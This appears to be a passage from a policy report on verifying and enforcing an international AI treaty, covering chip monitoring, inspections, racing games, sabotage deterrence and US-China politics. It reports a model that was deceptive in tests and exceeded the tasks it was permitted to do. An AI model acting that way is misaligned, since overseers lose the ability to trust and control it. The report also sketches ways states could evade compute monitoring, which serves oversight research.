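The chip layer would give inspectors the most detail. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a record of the chip's work and sign it with a secret key, so nobody could alter it unnoticed. But American inspectors would have to trust chips designed by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia. A designer under government pressure could build in a hidden way to switch off the records.

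Network taps avoid some of this problem because the two sides can design the devices together and attach them to chips that neither fully trusts. Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a secure processor next to each AI chip that can save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the developer's declaration. Neither method would reveal chips that inspectors did not know about.

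Analog sensors are less intrusive, since a power meter cannot read a model's weights. Training usually keeps many chips busy in a regular rhythm, while the load from answering users rises and falls with demand. But a developer could disguise the pattern by adding useless calculations, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a determined state. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the idea on an Nvidia H200, including training hidden within work declared as serving users. A data centre would be a harder test, because thousands of chips share its power supply and its operator may try to deceive the sensors.

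### What people can reveal

The other three layers rely on people and need no new hardware. They work much better when more people know the secret. Suppose each employee of a forbidden project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 87% with 200 employees (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but only about 18% with 20. A project that used AI agents for most of its work could therefore be much harder to expose. Employees in a police state might also be far less willing to risk reporting, so a treaty would need to give them a safe way to contact inspectors and perhaps promise them asylum.

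The United States may soon pay people to report chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that the Senate passed in May 2026, which would give informants 10–30% of any fines the government collected and require officials to investigate credible reports within 60 days. At the beginning of December it was not yet law. This approach would be hard to apply to a government that broke a treaty, because there might be no fine to pay the informant from.

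Biological weapons are a useful precedent because a laboratory that makes them can look like an ordinary vaccine factory. The Soviet Union joined the convention against them in the 1970s and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Human sources can expose activity that satellites miss, but in this case the exposure took well over a decade.

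Intelligence agencies can monitor another state without its permission, but they rarely show their evidence. In 2003 the United States presented intelligence to the UN Security Council about Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. A state accused of secret AI training could cite that episode, and other governments would find it hard to judge who was right. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving a violation.

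### Physical access in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they review need years of development, but they find that physical access can often replace unfinished technology. If chips cannot reliably report their location, inspectors can count them. If nobody can make a tamper-proof chip, cameras and seals can show whether someone has opened the server. As a last resort, the operator can turn off chips whose work inspectors cannot check, and the inspectors can make sure the chips stay off.

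Arms control provides a precedent for permanent on-site inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles at its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They did not need to see everything inside, because a missile had to leave through the gate. AI inspectors would also have to watch a data centre's network connections, because a model can be sent out through them.

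Limits on those connections could also prevent training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to anything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. Suppose its outside link carries 400 kilobytes per second, enough for 100,000 tokens at four bytes each. To help other groups train a model with 70 billion parameters, it would have to exchange an update for every parameter. At two bytes each, one full update is 140 gigabytes and would take about four days to send. A normal training run needs many thousands of updates.

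Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this method needs only minor changes to existing technology. But researchers are learning to train models with less communication between groups of chips. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind showed that such groups could train a language model together while communicating 500 times less. The limit on the links would therefore need a wide safety margin, which might slow some legitimate uses.

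Physical access is politically difficult because of the danger to secrets discussed earlier. Better technology would reduce the number of visits, so early inspections could be temporary while engineers develop and test the devices.

### Checking a claim without seeing the model

A developer could not simply give its weights to inspectors, because a rival might copy them. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides secure physically. Suppose a developer declares that it spent three months training a permitted model. Inspectors could check the claim as follows:

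1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a hash of each copy, and of the code and data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can practically reconstruct a large model from it.
2. After training, inspectors choose some intervals at random. The developer cannot know in advance which ones they will pick.
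3. The developer loads the files for those intervals into the shared cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
4. The cluster reports only whether the results match, and then erases the files.

If the developer had secretly used the chips for something else during an interval, it would normally have no correct result to show. When a share f of the intervals is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 10% of the intervals in a 1,000-interval training run were false, checking 30 would find a false one about 96% of the time while repeating only 3% of the computing. If only 1% were false, the same check would find one just 26% of the time.

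The cluster could also test what a model can do. Inspectors would load secret questions, for example about biological weapons, and learn only whether the model exceeded the agreed limit. The developer would not see the questions, so it could not train the model to evade them. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing is meant to protect both sides' data during such tests. The UK AI Security Institute has already used a version of it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues warn that present versions are probably hackable, so they may be good enough for dealing with a friendly company but not with a rival state. The tests would still have the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

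Repeating the work exactly is difficult because chips may add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the result. The cluster therefore has to accept an approximate match, and a cheater might exploit that tolerance. A cheater might also declare a calculation whose answer it already had, copy the old answer, and use the chips for something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved research problems.

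Nuclear disarmament shows how difficult it is to build a device that both sides trust. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a green or red light. The weapon's owner worried that the equipment would reveal the weapon's design, and the inspectors had to be sure that it had no hidden switch to turn on the green light. Engineers built prototypes, but the countries never used the system to verify a treaty. AI negotiators would have a similar problem with far more complicated equipment.

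### Undeclared data centres

Nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 that checking declared sites is not enough. The IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material, but after the Gulf War it discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site that inspectors had visited. States then negotiated an additional protocol that gave the agency more information and wider access.

Inspectors could look for a hidden data centre by its heat and electricity use, but both are less noticeable at smaller sites. The table combines the site descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU* with the time each site would need for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

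| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of its size |

In one study, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a 10-megawatt site could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in three days, and a site a hundredth of that size could reach it within a year while being almost invisible to satellites. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a much higher ceiling, but inspectors would have to rely mainly on tracking chips to enforce this one.

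Inspectors could not rely on electricity records to find hidden chips. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as an ordinary business, and there are millions of those. Even a 10-megawatt site could be a cryptocurrency mine or a factory, and inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation to see its records. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state deliberately hid its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

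Inspectors would need several sources of evidence to find secret sites. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 30% chance of revealing a secret site in a given year. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one source would reveal it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Monitoring devices in known data centres could not detect a secret site, but they could show whether any declared chips had gone missing.

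Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention who suspect a violation can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An AI treaty could make such inspections routine by choosing some sites at random each year, so that an inspection would not amount to an accusation.

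### Smuggling and training across many sites

An agreement would have to deal with existing chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), which researches illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Sponsors of the Senate's whistleblower bill cite reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. China would have less reason to smuggle under a treaty that let it buy chips for permitted uses. China would also have to declare chips it had obtained illegally, so the United States might need to offer an amnesty.

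A developer can also spread training across many sites. Instead of putting 10,000 chips at one site, it could put 500 at each of twenty sites, and each site would use only half a megawatt. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large training runs would encourage this, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a developer could also divide a run among cloud companies. Regulators could require those companies to share customer records, but this would not help with a developer that owned all its chips. A treaty should therefore count all the chips that one organisation controls, wherever they are.

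### Better algorithms and research without a trace

If training efficiency tripled each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today could be done within three years at a site that satellites cannot distinguish from an ordinary building. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot permanently prevent a given AI ability from spreading. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest systems while governments prepare defences against them. That is reasonable for dangers such as cyberattacks, which better software can reduce, but less reassuring for superintelligence, because nobody knows what an adequate defence would be.

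Research on better algorithms is even harder to monitor. A scientist can develop an idea on paper and test it on a handful of chips, far fewer than any of the hardware layers were designed to detect. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where leading researchers work. These methods could expose an organised programme, especially if well-known scientists suddenly stopped publishing, but not a good idea that a few people kept to themselves until the treaty collapsed.

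### How long the tools would take to build

States could begin declarations, inspections and interviews within months of an agreement, if they were willing to admit inspectors. Technical measures would take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version of a device that can be added to existing chips would take less than two years. Security features inside new chips would take longer to become common, because designers would have to develop them, factories would have to produce the chips, and owners would have to replace their old ones.

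If the latest rate measured by METR continued, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double more than six times in two years. Capable models could help engineers find flaws in verification devices, but they could also help a cheating state exploit those flaws. Governments would therefore benefit from starting work on the devices before they agree on limits. Baker and colleagues recommend public funding, pilot programmes and contests in which experts try to defeat each device. The United States and China could test a network tap on a small cluster running an openly available model, which wouldn't put either side's secrets at risk.

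## Why states and companies race, and how an agreement could be enforced

Inspections can show that a rival is keeping an agreement, but each side's reason to keep it depends on what it expects to gain by racing and what the others would do if they caught it cheating.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back AI development or race, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs below are invented. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both take risks and spend heavily without gaining a lasting lead. A state that holds back while the other races gets 0. The payoff for racing alone depends on whether the winner's system is safe.

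| Own choice | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if the system is safe for its maker | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if an unsafe system also harms its maker | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone yields 4, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone would not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's compliance would still gain by cheating.

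If racing alone pays only 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The best choice now depends on trust. If a state thinks the other will comply with probability p, holding back pays 3p on average and racing pays 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when

3p > 1 + p, so p > 1/2

Verification can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. A government that saw a 40% chance of the other state complying would expect 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from racing, so it would race even though it feared the technology. If inspections raised its estimate to 80%, it would expect 2.4 from holding back and 1.8 from racing, so it would hold back. Each state would also have a reason to admit inspectors, because it would want the other to trust it.

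Beliefs about the danger determine which game the states are playing. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 4 if the system is safe and 0 if it causes a catastrophe, and a government puts the probability of catastrophe at q. The expected payoff of racing alone is then 4(1 − q), and holding back is better when p, the probability that the other state complies, is greater than 1/(4q). The payoffs when the other state races stay the same, because its system is a danger whatever the first state does. With q at 50%, the government needs to be more than 50% confident of compliance. With q at 30%, it needs to be more than 83% confident, and at 25% or below even certainty of compliance is not enough.

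Many experts put the risk of extinction nearer 10%. That seems too low to support an agreement if catastrophe has a payoff of 0, which means that the government considers it no worse than losing the race. If the government valued a catastrophe at −20, a 10% risk would reduce the payoff for racing alone to 1.6, and holding back would be better whenever p exceeded 42%.

Both governments need to be persuaded. If Washington thought it was in a stag hunt but Beijing thought racing alone had a payoff of 4, Beijing would race, and Washington would expect this and race too. Evidence of danger that both governments accept is therefore more useful than secret research that convinces only one. Evidence about what the winner would gain also matters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the expectation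 that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If that expectation is wrong, states could take great risks for a lead that rivals would soon erase.

Real governments can also change course in response to each other's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gains 1 point a year until the other state finds out, and then loses 2 points a year because both race. One year of mutual racing would cancel the gains from two years of undetected cheating. The threat to resume the race could therefore keep the United States and China in an agreement even though no higher authority can punish them. The threat would fail if a cheater could build superintelligence before anyone noticed, because the other state could no longer retaliate effectively.

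### How knowledge of a rival can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams racing to build AI choose their safety precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability one minus the team's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

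The table applies their formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about rivals can raise the risk, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes 20% of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes full precautions. In this model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and reducing the number of teams usually does. But Armstrong and colleagues find that when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large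 advantage, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

This result may be weaker evidence against inspections than it seems, because the teams in the model cannot make an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could prevent the trust an agreement needs. Inspectors could avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and trust by reporting only whether each side had kept to the limits, as the shared computing clusters described in the previous section would do. A public ranking of each country's best models would be riskier, because a government that saw its lead shrinking might cut back on testing. Companies already publish such comparisons whenever they release a model, so the conditions in the table's safest column probably cannot be achieved.

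### What companies have done under competition

Anthropic was founded by people who wanted a more cautious AI company, so its conduct is a useful test of these models. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's main justification was a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. In the new policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

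Both games predict this decision, because a player who expects the other to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. We therefore can't infer from it whether Anthropic would hold back if its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulators stepping in. A company in a stag hunt would want such regulation because it would make rivals more likely to hold back. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might also want it, provided it bound everyone. The statements are weak evidence, however, because a company that prefers to race could also use them as a respectable excuse.

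OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September 2026, is harder to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma. The company had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. It was also better at completing demanding work without help, according to Reporter's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), so OpenAI gave up a product that could have helped it compete, even though no treaty or court had forced it to.

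The stag hunt explains this better, because a model that misleads customers about its work harms the company that sells it. OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited, since it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and planned to focus on the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable. It gave up a release, while a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues would require it to give up training. Companies may therefore restrain themselves when customers would notice a fault immediately, but still race when most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

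### Export controls and sanctions

An agreement could change the payoffs by penalising states that race. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, economic sanctions and visa bans against states that threaten their draft treaty. They would also reward members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

A penalty encourages a state to hold back only if it depends on whether that state races. Suppose that when the United States holds back, China gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back too. If American chip controls took away 1.5 points either way, China would get 2.5 by racing and 1.5 by holding back, so it would still gain a point by racing. If the United States lifted the controls for as long as China held back, China would get 3 by holding back and 2.5 by racing.

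The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to preserve its lead. The controls may slow China's developers, but they don't reward Beijing for slowing down voluntarily. In December 2025 President Trump said he would relax the controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A future administration could offer chips in return for inspections instead.

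Even conditional controls would work slowly, because a violator would keep the chips it already had. By the previous section's calculation, 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in three days. Controls also give the United States and its allies more power than China. But China could retaliate to some extent by restricting rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts, because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. It announced broad export controls on them in October 2025, then suspended the controls for a year under a trade truce with Washington. Each country could therefore hurt the other's industry if an AI agreement broke down, though a trade war would also harm states that had kept their promises.

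Economic sanctions have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 cases from the First World War onwards and judged about a third at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked 40 successes from an earlier edition of their study and accepted only five. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked best when the demand was modest. Asking a government to admit inspectors to one data centre might be modest enough, but abandoning superintelligence would be a very large demand if the government thought its survival depended on winning the race.

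### Access to markets and models

Macron's proposal to make market access conditional on the principles of the Paris Call would pressure companies directly. dpa-AFX reports no mechanism for it. A company could sign and then do nothing, so governments would have to make access depend on evidence of compliance, such as an independent evaluation.

How strongly a sales ban deters a company depends on how much the company sells in the participating countries. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year there and thinks a violation has a 50% chance of leading to a one-year ban. The expected loss of $5 billion would deter it from skipping a safety test that cost $100 million, but not from racing for a technology it expected to be worth trillions. A ban would have even less effect on a military laboratory that sold nothing.

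Governments can also withhold AI models from foreign users. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline to comply. Anthropic said the security concern behind the order did not justify it, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Withholding models as a penalty works within days, whereas chip controls can take years. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that G7 leaders then discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. A treaty could offer similar access to states that complied and withdraw it from those that didn't.

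However, each use of this power weakens it. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, and promised more money for France's AI industry. If many countries did the same, the United States would have fewer customers to threaten and the world would have more frontier developers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding competitors usually increases the danger.

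### The threat of sabotage

If trade penalties failed, a state might attack its rival's AI project. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed making this threat the basis of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would watch the other's AI development and threaten to disable any project that might give it total dominance. The attacks would form an escalation ladder:

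1. covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run;
2. open cyberattacks;
3. physical attacks on data centres;
4. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. But under MAIM, a state would attack before its rival finished the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this would be self-defence, because a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The clearest trigger would be what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems develop their successors without human help.

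In the prisoner's dilemma, such a threat could work without being certain. If sabotage had a chance x of destroying the project and reducing the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 0, the expected payoff for racing alone would be 4(1 − x), which is less than the 3 for holding back when x is above 25%. But sabotage might only delay the project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them, though MIRI concedes that the sample is small.

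If delaying an AI project is not enough, the attacker has to threaten targets outside it, which makes a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects attacks must spend money on defences, and its rivals could use early sabotage to warn it before they did anything worse. Both effects could plausibly slow a race, but this is a weaker claim than saying the threat would prevent superintelligence.

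Critics also doubt that either side could recognise the moment to attack. AI companies are automating their research gradually, so a rival could reach full automation through small steps, none of which seemed to justify a missile strike. MIRI also says the plan is circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with a vague limit. For example, no state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody outside the US government knows exactly what would provoke a military response. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react.

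False alarms are a serious problem because secret AI projects may be rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival has started a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies would detect it 90% of the time but would also raise an alarm in 5% of years without one. In 100 years they would raise about 1.8 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so only 27% of alarms would be true. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example in which China stockpiles chips for national cloud computing and American officials mistake this for a superintelligence project. Arnold also warns that a state that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

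Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway. But a government that had publicly committed to attacking after an alarm would find it harder to wait for better evidence.

Protecting AI models from theft creates another conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But many of the strong defences developers need to stop criminals and foreign spies from stealing their models would also stop sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear escalation.

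Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq then expanded the secret weapons programme described in the previous section. An attack on a large data centre could likewise lead a state to divide its chips among smaller, hidden sites.

Some RAND researchers look for stability without threats of preventive war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Resilience could make an agreement easier to reach. In the stag hunt, if better defences raised the payoff for holding back against a racing rival from 0 to 0.5, a state would need only 33% confidence that the rival would comply, instead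 of 50%. Better defences would do little against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, where spies and inspectors can count physical equipment. This would bring MAIM closer to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which also allows members to disrupt superintelligence projects as a last resort. Attacks would still be dangerous, but states would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation.

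### Withdrawal and cheating under earlier treaties

Most arms control treaties let members leave. A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. While North Korea was a member, it built a plant for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel and produced its first plutonium there. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea has carried out five more tests since then.

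An AI treaty would be vulnerable to the same strategy, since a state could build large monitored data centres for permitted work and then expel the inspectors. A three-month notice period would give little protection if the state needed only days to train a forbidden model. Negotiators could require chips bought under the treaty to stay under seal after a withdrawal, or spread data centres across countries so that none had enough chips to break the limit quickly. A government determined to leave might ignore the seals. Spreading out the data centres would be harder to evade, but it would require the United States and China to give up computing power they already have.

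The nuclear treaty has still done a good deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged states, so the treaty is only part of the explanation.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been much weaker. It entered into force in 1975 without inspections, and states can take a complaint only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had violated the convention, but Russia faced no formal penalty. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose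 commercial secrets and doubted that they would catch cheaters. AI companies could raise both objections to an AI treaty.

States can prevent a veto from blocking penalties by agreeing in advance that the penalties will take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could thus use its veto to restore sanctions but not to prevent them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but they refused to recognise them, and the procedure could not make them comply.

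The deal also failed because the United States left it in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits the following year. A state that expects penalties whether or not it complies has little reason to comply, as in the example of unconditional chip controls. An AI agreement would therefore need to protect its rewards from a change of government, perhaps by delivering chips in stages as inspectors confirmed each step.

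The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has the best record, partly because its members combined penalties with help. In the mid-1990s Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals. The other members restricted its exports of those chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. Members of an AI agreement could similarly respond to a violation caused by poor regulation by giving the regulator money and inspectors, and keep the harshest penalties for deliberate cheating.

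Even the Montreal Protocol was violated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended in 2010, had been rising for several years. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply. Other countries could detect the violation without China's permission because the chemical had drifted across the border. A forbidden training run leaves no such trace in the air, so an AI agreement could not count on detecting violations this way, or on still having time to correct one discovered several years late.

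## Political and institutional obstacles to an agreement

Before states can enforce an agreement, enough of them have to want one and approve it through their own institutions. As of early December 2026, the United States rejects international authority over AI. China supports a role for the UN but opposes the chip controls that slow its companies. Many smaller states want help and a say in the rules.

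### The United States

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He gave his reasons in New Delhi five months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI rules should serve the needs of particular people and must therefore be local, that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries, and that safety could become a pretext for tyrannical control. The last argument is strong against a body that keeps registers of chips and researchers, but much weaker against an agreement to report accidents.

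The US administration accepts some cooperation on AI but rejects global governance of it. In June 2026 a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). After the September summit with China, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

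Trump's own statements are less consistent. He promised the UN in September that he would not stifle AI. At the Shenzhen summit in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that he later told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions.

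Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued for talks with Beijing. On 10 November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times also reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. On 20 November Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He therefore supports talks about accidents and testing, but not an agreement that would end the American lead.

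### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
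2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The accord leaves room for stricter measures, stating that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

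Despite the hostile rhetoric about global governance, the accord overlaps with the Call for Control that Norway and Finland published a week earlier, since both propose outside evaluators. If Congress turned the accord into law, American developers would have to do part of what the Call's signatories ask, without any international body. But the auditors would report to the company's board, so other governments would still depend on what the company or the US government chose to tell them.

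Trump also ordered officials that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This complicates treaty drafting, because a ban on "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot in official American usage. Beijing has kept the older term. Its account of the September summit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

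### China

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI and a stronger voice for developing countries. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. It does not name the first broad American chip controls, introduced a year earlier, but clearly condemns them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes a fundamental difference between the two countries over the UN's role and the values that rules should reflect.

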